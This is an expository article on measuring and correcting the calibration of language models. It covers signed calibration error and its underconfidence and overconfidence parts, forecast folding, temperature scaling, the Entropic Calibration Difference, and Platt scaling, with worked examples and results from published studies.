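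A small neural network maps the language model's internal activity at the end of each prompt to a point in a 128-dimensional space. The estimated error for a question is an average of the errors on training questions, weighted toward those nearest to it in this space. If underconfident and overconfident answers are close together, their errors cancel and the averages are close to zero. The researchers therefore train the network to maximize the squares of these averages, which separates the two kinds of answer.

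The network could isolate every question, so that each average would reflect just one answer. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty when a question has too few close neighbours. They choose the method's other settings by how well the estimated errors correct the model's confidence on separate validation data. They then evaluate the result on test questions, using only training questions as neighbours.

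Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tried the method on 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters, one underconfident, one overconfident and one calibrated. The reliability diagram for all the data looked nearly perfect, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. In a second artificial dataset, where the error varied in waves, the method did worst when the waves were both weak and closely spaced.

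They then applied it to 12 language models, three each from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Three of the four datasets were multiple-choice exams: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and the medical MedMCQA. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies, each labeled with the reply a person preferred.

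For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers identified two regions of questions, one with estimated underconfidence of more than 5 points and one with estimated overconfidence of more than 5 points. They took the region with the higher smooth calibration error and compared its error with that of the whole test. In 18 combinations, the region's error was higher by at least 0.06, and those regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the difference was 0.124. Other combinations showed little or no hidden error. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was no more than 0.02 on any dataset.

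Some of the 18 cases may reflect overconfidence rather than hidden underconfidence. Smooth calibration error has no sign, so a region can have a higher error than the whole because the model is more overconfident there than elsewhere. One of the largest differences, 0.110 for Gemma 3 1B on MMLU-Pro, comes from only 0.7% of the test questions, or about eight.

Seven of the 18 combinations involve HH-RLHF, where the direction of miscalibration needs careful interpretation. "Confidence" in that dataset is the probability that the person preferred the first reply. As with forecasts of events, if this probability is below 50% but still too high, the model is underconfident in its own choice, which here is the second reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count this as overconfidence. The exam datasets use the model's confidence in the option it chose, so they are better evidence of underconfidence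 and overconfidence in the usual sense.

A search for badly calibrated regions can also find some by chance. To check this, the researchers shuffled the correctness labels in the training and validation data for six combinations and repeated the procedure 20 times for each. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the average difference fell from 0.124 to 0.025, so most of the original difference was probably real. For Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, the shuffled data still gave 0.063, compared with 0.135 for the real labels. A difference of 0.06 in that combination could therefore be due to chance, which makes the smaller differences among the 18 less convincing. The regions were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the sign of the estimated error agreed on roughly 79% to 91% of test questions.

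Sorting questions by subject might not reveal these regions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared the regions with subject categories for Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro and found that underconfident and overconfident regions both contained a mixture of subjects. They don't explain why a model is underconfident in one region and overconfident in another, so the regions may or may not correspond to easy and hard questions.

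In several model families, the estimated errors varied more from question to question in larger models. On HH-RLHF, their standard deviation was 0.154 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.199 for Qwen3 8B, and 0.126 for Ministral 3 3B and 0.173 for Ministral 3 14B. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly, with confidence coming to match accuracy in some areas but not in others. The extra error in the worst region did not rise consistently with size. For the Llama models on HH-RLHF, it was 0.011 at 1B, 0.106 at 3B and 0.002 at 8B. The study is weak evidence for a general effect of size because it tested only three sizes per family and no model above 14 billion parameters.

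## Signed calibration error and its two parts

To find the direction of a model's miscalibration, an evaluator can leave the absolute value out of the ECE formula. Each bin then contributes its bin gap, which is its mean confidence minus its accuracy with the sign kept. The weighted sum of the bin gaps is the net signed error:

Net signed error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × (confₘ − accₘ)

Model A's three bins contribute −0.06, −0.04 and +0.01, so its net signed error is −0.09. The minus sign means the model is underconfident overall.

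### Why the bins no longer matter

A bin's mean confidence times its number of answers is the sum of the confidences in the bin. Its accuracy times the same number is its count of correct answers. The formula therefore simplifies in two lines:

Net signed error = Σ (sum of confidences in bin *m* − correct answers in bin *m*) / *N*

= (sum of all confidences − all correct answers) / *N* = mean confidence − accuracy

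Each answer is in exactly one bin, so the bins add up to the same totals wherever their edges are. The resulting score is the one psychologists have used since the 1970s, and it can be calculated without bins. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, groups measures of this kind as global metrics and notes that using them is equivalent to putting the whole dataset in a single bin.

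If a model is calibrated, we should expect its number of correct answers to equal the sum of its confidences. Model A's confidences in its 1,000 answers add up to 750, but it got 840 right. The 90 extra correct answers mean it is underconfident by 9 percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Net signed error | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |
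| ECE | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

ECE is never smaller than the size of the net signed error, because the absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values. The two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. If ECE is larger, as it is for all three models here, the model is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others. Lane gives the same rule.

The proof assumes that each bin gap uses the mean confidence of the answers in the bin. Some evaluators use the midpoint of the bin instead, which makes the net signed error depend on the bin edges. With ten equal-width bins that include their lower edges, Model A's answers at 0.60 and 0.80 count as 0.65 and 0.85, and its net signed error shrinks to −0.05. With bins that include their upper edges, the same answers count as 0.55 and 0.75, and the error grows to −0.13. The proof also assumes that every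 answer falls in a bin, but an answer with a confidence of exactly 0 can fall outside them.

Lane also lists a ratio that shows the direction of the error, the expected number of cases divided by the observed number. For a model's own answers, this is mean confidence divided by accuracy, so a value below 1 means underconfidence. Model A scores 0.89 and Model B 1.14. The ratio is more informative than the net signed error when confidence and accuracy are both low. A model with a mean confidence of 1% and an accuracy of 2% has a net signed error of only −0.01, but its ratio is 0.5. Some papers report the inverse, so readers also need to check which number is divided by which.

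### One measure with several names and two signs

Machine-learning researchers have introduced signed versions of ECE several times. *ProSelfLC* (2022) proposed a "Generic coarse Signed Calibration Error" as a simpler and faster alternative to ECE. The Expected Signed Calibration Error (ESCE) comes from medicine, where *Generalizable calibrated machine learning models for real-time atrial fibrillation risk prediction* (Verhaeghe, De Corte and colleagues, 2023) used it for models that predict an irregular heartbeat in intensive-care patients. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) introduced the Miscalibration Score, and *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a signed ECE. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) presented the Net Calibration Error (NCE) in a study of language models.

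All of the measures in the table below compare mean confidence with accuracy, but they don't all subtract in the same order.

| Measure | Calculation | Underconfidence is | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' score | Confidence − accuracy | Negative | −0.09 |
| Miscalibration Score | Confidence − accuracy | Negative | −0.09 |
| Expected Signed Calibration Error | Accuracy − confidence | Positive | +0.09 |
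| Signed ECE | Accuracy − confidence | Positive | +0.09 |
| Net Calibration Error | Accuracy − confidence | Positive | +0.09 |

Measures with the same name can have opposite signs. The table gives ESCE as Sumler and colleagues and Lane define it, but *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) cites the same 2023 paper and describes negative values of ESCE as underconfidence. Lane treats the Miscalibration Score as another name for ESCE and gives both the same formula, which reverses the sign that Ao and colleagues chose. In *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022), ESCE instead stands for expected strong calibration error, an unsigned distance between a model's full set of class probabilities and the true ones. The safest way to check a paper's sign convention is to find a model in it with a published mean confidence and accuracy, and subtract one from the other.

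Some published versions also keep features of ECE that a signed measure doesn't need. Lane reports that Verhaeghe and colleagues averaged ESCE over many bin widths, from 0.005 to 0.05, to make it less variable. Averaging over bin widths can help with ECE, but the signed error is the same for every bin width as long as the bin gaps use mean confidence.

Ao and colleagues weight the score by class, which can change the result. They compute the score for each class of image or text, total the underconfident and overconfident classes separately, and multiply each total by that group's share of the classes. This keeps a few badly calibrated classes from dominating, but the score no longer equals mean confidence minus accuracy and can even have the opposite sign. For example, if 90% of the classes contribute +0.05 in total and the other 10% contribute −0.10, the net signed error is −0.05 but the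 class-weighted score is +0.035. By this score, nine of 13 image classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Ao and colleagues had not expected this of recent models. Most of the nine were variants of the vision transformer, then a fairly new design.

Seligmann and colleagues extended the idea to models that predict a number, such as the wealth of a village in a satellite image. Such a model can give a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. If the ranges contain 90% of the true values, they are too wide, and the model is underconfident. The signed score averages the difference between the intended and actual percentages over several confidence levels.

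### The Net Calibration Error experiment

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM 2. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what a signed measure adds to ECE. For each of three tasks, the researchers drew 100 random items from a standard dataset and asked the models to write a confidence between 0 and 100% beside every answer.

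In the sentiment task, the models labelled sentences as positive or negative. The mathematics task used school word problems, with a prompt to give an answer and a confidence but no working. In the third task, the models had to find the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 needed repeated instructions to do this, so the researchers left both models out. The table gives all figures in percentage points, with the sign of NCE reversed so that underconfidence is negative.

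| Task | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Net signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 13.5 | −13.5 |
| Sentiment | GPT-3.5 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 3.55 | −0.15 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA 2 | 91.0 | 80.6 | 13.4 | −10.4 |
| Sentiment | PaLM 2 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 14.0 | −10.6 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 7.20 | +6.80 |
| Mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 25.0 | 99.8 | 74.8 | +74.8 |
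| Mathematics | LLaMA 2 | 43.0 | 94.7 | 51.7 | +51.7 |
| Mathematics | PaLM 2 | 56.0 | 99.6 | 43.6 | +43.6 |
| Names | GPT-4 | 95.3 | 97.9 | 2.53 | +2.58 |
| Names | GPT-3.5 | 82.7 | 95.5 | 12.7 | +12.7 |

GPT-4 on sentiment and GPT-3.5 on names had similar ECEs (13.5 and 12.7), but their signed errors show that GPT-4 was underconfident and GPT-3.5 was overconfident.

On sentiment, GPT-3.5 had by far the lowest ECE, although it was also the least accurate model. All four models stated a mean confidence between 76.9% and 80.6%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy happened to be in that range. The other three were right at least 90% of the time, so they were underconfident. The pattern was similar on mathematics, but at higher confidence. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a mean confidence of 99.8%, while GPT-4 was right on 93% of the problems and GPT-3.5 on 25%.

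The paper interprets GPT-3.5's NCE of −74.8 on mathematics as underconfidence in every bin, although by its own rule a negative NCE means overconfidence. The model is right a quarter of the time with almost total confidence, and the same passage describes it as overconfident a few sentences earlier. The sign is easy to misread because NCE subtracts confidence from accuracy, which makes overconfidence negative.

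The figures for GPT-4 on names are also slightly inconsistent. The net signed error (2.58) is larger than ECE (2.53), which is impossible if both describe the same answers. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, but comparing the two measures is a quick way to check a published table.

The researchers ran each task only once per model, and 100 items are few for measuring small errors. One more wrong answer on sentiment would have moved GPT-3.5's net signed error from −0.15 to +0.85 points, so its sign means nothing. GPT-4's 13.5 points of underconfidence are much harder to explain by chance.

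Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also tested two models that can read images, asking them questions about 39 photographs taken in Japan, such as how many birds were in the picture. Both models answered correctly about half the time, and both were overconfident, GPT-4V by 11.3 points and Google's Gemini Pro Vision by 38.4.

### Separating underconfidence from overconfidence

The main objection to the net signed error is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Model C has a net signed error of zero although it is miscalibrated in every bin. In one of Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's artificial examples, the net error is zero and ECE is 60 points. They conclude that NCE alone does not measure the quality of calibration and should be reported with ECE.

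Some researchers think cancellation seldom matters in practice. Seligmann and colleagues found that the size of their signed error was usually very close to ECE, because most of their models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions, but they still report both. Chiron and colleagues also call cancellation between bins rare, arguing that miscalibration tends to be systematic. The 2023 language model results support this view only in part. The two measures differ by 0.4 points or less in seven of the table's ten rows. In the other three, all on sentiment, they differ by at least 3 points, and for GPT-3.5 the difference is nearly as large as the ECE itself.

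A simple remedy is to total the underconfident and overconfident bins separately. Let *U* be the underconfidence part and *O* the overconfidence part:

*U* = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × (accₘ − confₘ), over the bins where accuracy is higher than confidence

*O* = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × (confₘ − accₘ), over the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy

Neither part can be negative. ECE counts every error as positive, so it is their sum, and the net signed error is their difference:

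ECE = *O* + *U*

Net signed error = *O* − *U*

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives *U*, and adding them and halving gives *O*:

*U* = (ECE − net signed error) / 2

*O* = (ECE + net signed error) / 2

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Net signed error | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Underconfidence part (*U*) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
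| Overconfidence part (*O*) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 |

Model C can no longer pass for a calibrated model, because a calibrated model would have zero in both of the last two rows.

These formulas can be used to calculate the two parts from any paper that gives ECE, mean confidence and accuracy, even if it doesn't describe the individual bins. On sentiment, GPT-4's ECE of 13.5 points was all underconfidence. LLaMA 2 had 11.9 points of underconfidence and 1.5 of overconfidence, and PaLM 2 had 12.3 and 1.7. GPT-3.5 had 1.85 points of underconfidence and 1.70 of overconfidence, which nearly cancelled, so its net signed error was close to zero.

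The calculation works only if all three figures come from the same answers and ECE is the standard version for the model's top answer. Root-mean-square error, for example, is not the sum of *O* and *U*. Inconsistent figures can produce impossible results, such as a negative underconfidence part of −0.025 points for GPT-4 on names.

A small part may also come from a single answer. The formulas give GPT-4 an underconfidence part of 0.2 points in mathematics. In a test of 100 questions, one correct answer with 80% confidence, alone in its bin, would produce this value, because its 20-point gap would be divided by 100. The value is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-4 was underconfident on some kinds of problem.

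The two parts also don't show where on the confidence scale the errors are. Suppose Model D gives the same confidences as Model C but gets 185 of its 400 answers right at 0.60, 375 of 400 at 0.80, and 190 of 200 at 0.95. It is overconfident by 13.75 points at 0.60, underconfident by 13.75 points at 0.80, and calibrated at 0.95. Model D has the same accuracy, ECE, net signed error and two parts as Model C. But if a company accepts every answer with at least 80% confidence, it accepts 35 wrong answers from Model D and 145 from Model C. Someone choosing a threshold therefore needs the individual bin gaps or a reliability diagram.

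### What the two parts depend on

The net signed error does not depend on the choice of bins, but ECE does, so *U* and *O* also depend on it. Because the difference between *U* and *O* is fixed, any change in ECE is split equally between them. If narrower bins raise ECE by 0.02, *U* and *O* each rise by 0.01.

When Model A's answers at 0.80 and 0.95 share a bin, for example, ECE drops from 0.11 to 0.09. The underconfidence part drops from 0.10 to 0.09 and the overconfidence part from 0.01 to zero, which hides the overconfidence at 0.95. For Model C, a single bin would reduce both parts to zero.

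However, no choice of bins can reduce Model A's underconfidence part, *U*, below 0.09, because the net signed error is always −0.09 and *O* can't be negative. In general, the underconfidence part is at least as large as the net underconfidence. When the net signed error is close to zero, this rule gives no useful minimum, so the bins used to calculate the parts need to be reported with them.

Berta and colleagues define the two parts without bins, as properties of the model over all the cases it might meet. For a model's confidence in its own answers, their definitions amount to:

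*U* = E[max(0, P(correct | confidence) − confidence)]

*O* = E[max(0, confidence − P(correct | confidence))]

The symbols mean the same as in the population version of ECE. At any confidence level, the model is underconfident, overconfident or calibrated, so at most one of the two expressions is above zero. Adding them therefore gives the population ECE. Berta and colleagues estimate both parts with V-ECE, a method that learns a correction to the model's confidence and needs no bins.

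Even this version can't separate errors that cancel at a single confidence level. Both parts are zero for the earlier example of a model that gives 80% confidence to easy and hard questions alike.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* uses "overconfidence" and "underconfidence" for two quantities that are easy to mistake for *O* and *U*. Overconfidence is the average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence is the average doubt (1 minus confidence) on right ones. For Model A, they are 0.69 and 0.24. Multiplying them by the shares of wrong and right answers, respectively, gives 0.111 and 0.201. The difference is −0.09, which is again the net signed error. The paper proves that ECE is at least the absolute value of this weighted difference.

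Even a calibrated model has both overconfidence and underconfidence in this sense if it makes mistakes. If it gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, both weighted quantities are 0.16. The two are equal in any calibrated model, so a difference between them is evidence of miscalibration, but neither is evidence of it on its own.

### Folding event forecasts

All of these measures assume that confidence refers to an answer the model has chosen, so an evaluator needs to fold event forecasts first. Folding restates each forecast as confidence in the outcome with the higher forecast probability, so 30% for rain becomes 70% for no rain.

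Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, half at 0.30 and half at 0.70. Both kinds are too close to 50%.

| Forecast | Events | Happened | Gap before folding | Folded confidence | Favoured outcome occurred | Gap after folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 500 | 100 (20%) | +0.10 | 0.70 | 400 (80%) | −0.10 |
| 0.70 | 500 | 400 (80%) | −0.10 | 0.70 | 400 (80%) | −0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 0 | 0.70 | 800 (80%) | −0.10 |

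Before folding, the net signed error is zero, and splitting ECE gives *U* = 0.05 and *O* = 0.05, as if half of the error were overconfidence. After folding, *U* is 0.10 and *O* is zero, which shows that all of the error is underconfidence. ECE is 0.10 both before and after.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a formula for folding. If *f* is the forecast probability of an event, confidence is max(*f*, 1 − *f*). When *f* is at least 1/2, the prediction is that the event will happen, and otherwise that it won't. Accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

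Folding can change the signed error substantially. Sumler and colleagues calculated ESCE without folding, from the probability of one fixed class. In a simulation with 10,000 forecasts, they distorted the true probabilities with random noise. In the noisiest case, ECE was 0.404 but ESCE was only 0.0064, which they explain by errors with opposite signs cancelling. Events with forecasts below 10% happened about 45 percentage points more often than forecast, and events with forecasts above 90% happened about 43 points less often. Despite the opposite signs, the forecasts were far too confident in both cases. They were also too confident in the other eight bins, so after folding nothing cancels, and the net signed error is +0.404, the same size as ECE.

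In another of their tests, the sign of the ESCE is misleading. BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model that they used to detect hate speech, was overconfident in nine of the ten bins, where its probabilities were further from 50% than the outcomes justified. Yet its ESCE was +0.020, which suggests slight underconfidence because ESCE subtracts confidence from accuracy. The score was positive because hate speech was 2 percentage points more common in the test than the model's probabilities implied.

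A doctor who uses a model to predict atrial fibrillation may mainly want to know whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk, and the unfolded error shows this. But calling the result overconfidence or underconfidence is misleading. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop the condition 5% of the time, the unfolded gap is +0.05, and the model overestimates the risk. After folding, the model is 90% confident that each patient will stay free of the condition and is right 95% of the time, so it is underconfident. For rare events, where nearly all forecasts are below 50%, the folded and unfolded errors almost always have opposite signs.

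Folding can also cause errors to cancel if it puts forecasts from both sides of 50% in the same bin. Suppose events forecast at 0.30 happen 20% of the time, and an equal number of events forecast at 0.70 happen 60% of the time. The model is underconfident by 10 points on the low forecasts and overconfident by 10 points on the high ones. The folded bin has a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 70%, so the model looks calibrated.

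To avoid this, an evaluator can bin the original forecasts and fold them only when calculating the gaps. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* defines ECE in this way. Berta and colleagues' definition for two-class problems also keeps forecasts above 1/2 separate from those below. They take the difference *f* − *C*, where *C* is the true probability of the event when the model gives forecast *f*, and multiply it by +1 if *f* is above 1/2 and by −1 if *f* is below. A positive result counts towards the overconfidence part and a negative one towards the underconfidence part. The definition leaves out forecasts of exactly 1/2, which favour neither outcome. In the example, *U* = 0.05 and *O* = 0.05, so both errors remain visible, although the net signed error is still zero.

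## Finding the direction without bins, and correcting it

The net signed error hides errors that cancel, and the two parts of ECE depend on the bins. Another way to find the direction of a model's error is to correct its confidences and see which way they have to move. The most common correction, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number, which can serve as a signed measure.

### How temperature scaling works

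A language model computes a logit for each option, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit *z* by the same positive number *T* before this step:

probability of option *k* = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose four options have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The top option gets a probability of 61% with *T* = 1, 43% with *T* = 2 and 85% with *T* = 0.5. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

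To fit *T*, a developer takes questions with known answers and finds the value that gives the lowest log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability of the correct option). Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. When they allowed a separate multiplier for each class, the fitted multipliers came out almost equal, so the extra multipliers helped little.

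Stated confidence doesn't come with logits, but the formula logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) converts a probability *p* into one. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) divides this logit by *T* and converts the result back into a probability. This method treats every answer as a choice between "right" and "wrong", and it leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged. The calculations for the imaginary models below use this version.

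### Reading the fitted temperature

A model was overconfident if its fitted temperature is above 1, which lowers the confidence in its top option, and underconfident if the temperature is below 1, which raises it. Chiron and colleagues use this rule during training. After each pass through the data, they fit a temperature, then tighten or loosen a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input, until the fitted temperature settles at 1.

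Most published temperatures for language models are above 1. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested general-purpose models as content moderators, reports temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. The highest temperature, about 47.9, is in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for a model's stated confidences on medical exam questions. It compressed confidences between 50% and 100% into a range from 50% to 62%. The exact temperature depends on how the calculation treats a stated 100%, whose logit is infinite.

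Laya, the text classifier that needed a temperature of 0.469 in Nandakishore's test, is a counterexample, but even for Laya the direction can vary with the kind of question. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted an extra temperature for each group of questions, on top of the one Laya's software had already applied. In one group the software had applied 0.50 and the best total temperature was 2.10, so the published confidences were much too high. In another it had applied 1.76 and the best total was lower, so they were too low. A single extra temperature could not have corrected both groups. A temperature is also a signed measure only of the confidences it was fitted to. The second group's total could be above 1, which would mean that the raw logits were overconfident although the published confidences were underconfident.

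The direction of the temperature change is easy to get backwards. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) correctly explains that a very low temperature makes a classifier overconfident, but later in the same paragraph recommends lowering the temperature to reduce overconfidence.

Their method is a useful alternative to minimising log loss. It picks the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy, which makes the net signed error zero. The two methods gave similar temperatures on eight combinations of image classifier and dataset, all of them overconfident. For one network the temperatures were 1.78 and 1.86, and for another they were 2.14 and 2.28. Other researchers, including those who tested Gemma, choose the temperature that minimises ECE.

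The three criteria can differ much more than this. In the table, each confidence value has its own bin.

| Criterion for choosing *T* | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest log loss | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| Mean confidence equals accuracy | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Lowest ECE | 0.37 | 1.64 |

All three temperatures for Model A are below 1, so it was underconfident by every criterion. For Model C, matching the means requires no correction because its net signed error is already zero, but the other two criteria require lowering its confidence. Temperatures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same criterion.

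No temperature can fully correct Model A. The log-loss temperature changes its confidences from 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to about 0.63, 0.85 and 0.98. The first two move towards their accuracies of 0.75 and 0.90, but the third moves further from its accuracy of 0.90, so ECE falls only from 0.11 to 0.083.

Temperature scaling is also of limited use when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that the differences between logits are then so large that their exact size is mostly noise. A high temperature could still lower the average confidence, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Applying the temperature earlier, to every token as the model generates its answers, can work better. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature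 Scaling* (2026) found that tuning one such temperature improved both calibration and discrimination. Discrimination can change here because the temperature affects which answers the model samples.

### The Entropic Calibration Difference

Sumler and colleagues proposed a signed measure that needs neither bins nor a fitted temperature. Their Entropic Calibration Difference (ECD) is, for right-or-wrong answers:

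ECD = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) × logit(*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A negative score means underconfidence and a positive one overconfidence. ECD is also the model's log loss minus the log loss expected if its confidences were correct. An underconfident model's log loss is lower than that expected loss, so its score is negative. Sumler and colleagues prove in a later version of the paper that a calibrated model's expected score is zero.

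The sign of ECD shows which way the log-loss temperature will move. To see why, let *β* = 1/*T* and *z*ᵢ = logit(*p*ᵢ), and let *q*ᵢ be the confidence after scaling, so that logit(*q*ᵢ) = *βz*ᵢ. The log loss is:

*L*(*β*) = (1/*N*) Σ [ln(1 + exp(*βz*ᵢ)) − *x*ᵢ*βz*ᵢ]

Its slope with respect to *β* is:

d*L*/d*β* = (1/*N*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) × *z*ᵢ

At *β* = 1 the confidences are unchanged, so *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ and the slope is exactly ECD. The second derivative is the average of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ², which is never negative, so the loss has no separate local minima. If ECD is negative, the loss is still falling at *β* = 1, so the best *β* is above 1 and the best temperature is below 1. If ECD is positive, the best temperature is above 1. At the fitted temperature, the slope and the ECD of the corrected confidences are both zero. Guo and colleagues had observed the same thing in a different form, that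 log loss and entropy (the expected loss under the model's own probabilities) are equal after temperature scaling.

The formula gives these results for Models A and C. Each contribution is the bin gap multiplied by the logit and by the bin's share of the answers.

| Confidence | Logit | Model A gap | Model A contribution | Model C gap | Model C contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.15 | −0.024 | −0.1375 | −0.022 |
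| 0.80 | 1.386 | −0.10 | −0.055 | +0.10 | +0.055 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | +0.05 | +0.029 | +0.075 | +0.044 |
| ECD | | | −0.050 | | +0.077 |

Model A is underconfident by this measure too. Model C's net signed error is zero, but it looks overconfident here because ECD gives more weight to errors at high confidence. A gap at 0.95 counts about seven times as much as the same gap at 0.60. Model C is underconfident only at 0.60, where errors get the least weight.

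Correcting Model C in the direction ECD indicates, using the log-loss temperature of 1.39, lowers its ECE from 0.11 to 0.082 but also lowers its mean confidence from 75% to 70%. Accuracy is still 75%, so the corrected model is underconfident by 5 points overall.

The weights also distinguish Model C from Model D, which had the same ECE, net signed error and two parts. Model D is overconfident at 0.60 and underconfident at 0.80, and its ECD is −0.054.

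### How asymmetric the measure is

Sumler and colleagues want ECD to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which they regard as safer, and for single answers it does. A right answer's score is lowest, at about −0.28, when the confidence is 78%. At higher confidence the score rises towards zero because the answer is less underconfident. A wrong answer scores about +1.00 at 78% confidence and +4.55 at 99%, with no upper limit. If a model states 100% confidence in even one wrong answer, its ECD is infinite unless the evaluator first caps the confidences, and the choice of cap then affects the score.

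Over many answers with the same confidence, however, the asymmetry disappears. Together they contribute the gap times the logit, so 10 points of underconfidence and 10 points of overconfidence have equal and opposite effects. Model B, whose gaps are the reverse of Model A's, scores +0.050, while Model A scores −0.050. The maximum size of the gaps still differs, since at 95% confidence a model can be underconfident by at most 5 points but overconfident by up to 95.

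ECD doesn't require folding, because folding a forecast below 50% reverses the sign of both factors in the formula and leaves their product unchanged. This is why Sumler and colleagues got an ECD of +0.477 for BERTimbau, the overconfident hate-speech detector that had looked slightly underconfident by their unfolded signed ECE.

For tasks with more than two classes, the later version of the paper uses a simplified formula that can give the wrong sign. It replaces *p* with the probability of the true class and always sets *x* to 1. Suppose a model gives four options 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and these probabilities are exactly right. The simplified score is +0.76, although the model is calibrated. This may explain why a ResNet50 on ImageNet scored +0.875, even though Sumler and colleagues describe most of its probabilities as underconfident. Their proof that a calibrated model scores zero applies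 only to the original formula, which compares the full set of probabilities with the outcome.

### When 30% confidence is too low and too extreme

Suppose a model gives 30% confidence to a group of answers and gets 40% of them right. The gap, confidence minus accuracy, is −0.10, so the model is underconfident. But the logit of 0.30 is −0.847, and multiplying it by the gap gives an ECD of +0.085, which indicates overconfidence.

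The measures disagree because they are based on different beliefs. The gap is based on the model's confidence that its answer is right, which is too low, at 30% when the model is right 40% of the time. ECD is based on whichever outcome the model thinks more likely, "right" or "wrong". Here that is "wrong", and the model is overconfident because it is 70% sure that its answer is wrong but is correct about this only 60% of the time. Berta and colleagues also define overconfidence in two-class problems by the more likely outcome according to the model, so their definition would agree with ECD if applied to right and wrong answers.

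Both views lead to the same correction. A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, so it lowers confidences above 50% and raises those below it, for example from 30% to 40%. If many of a model's stated confidences are below 50%, the fitted temperature alone is therefore not enough to decide whether the model is underconfident.

The conflict usually disappears if the evaluator has the probabilities of all the options. Say a model gives its chosen option 30% and each of three others 23.3%, and the chosen option is correct 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The full version of ECD is then −0.025, which agrees with the gap. A temperature below 1 raises the top option's probability, because the minimum for the top option is 25% with four options, compared with 50% with two.

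### Calibration slope and intercept

Confidences can be wrong in how spread out they are or in their general level, and temperature scaling has only one number to correct both. Clinical statisticians, who check whether predicted risks match what happens to patients, use two numbers for these two kinds of error. They fit the equation

logit(corrected probability) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

to the outcomes by logistic regression. A slope *b* above 1 means that the original probabilities were too close together, and one below 1 means that they were too far apart. To measure the general level, statisticians often fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept *a*. For a model's confidence in its own answers, a positive intercept then means that the confidences were too low overall.

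Machine-learning researchers call the same equation Platt scaling. Temperature scaling is the special case with an intercept of zero and a slope of 1/*T*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

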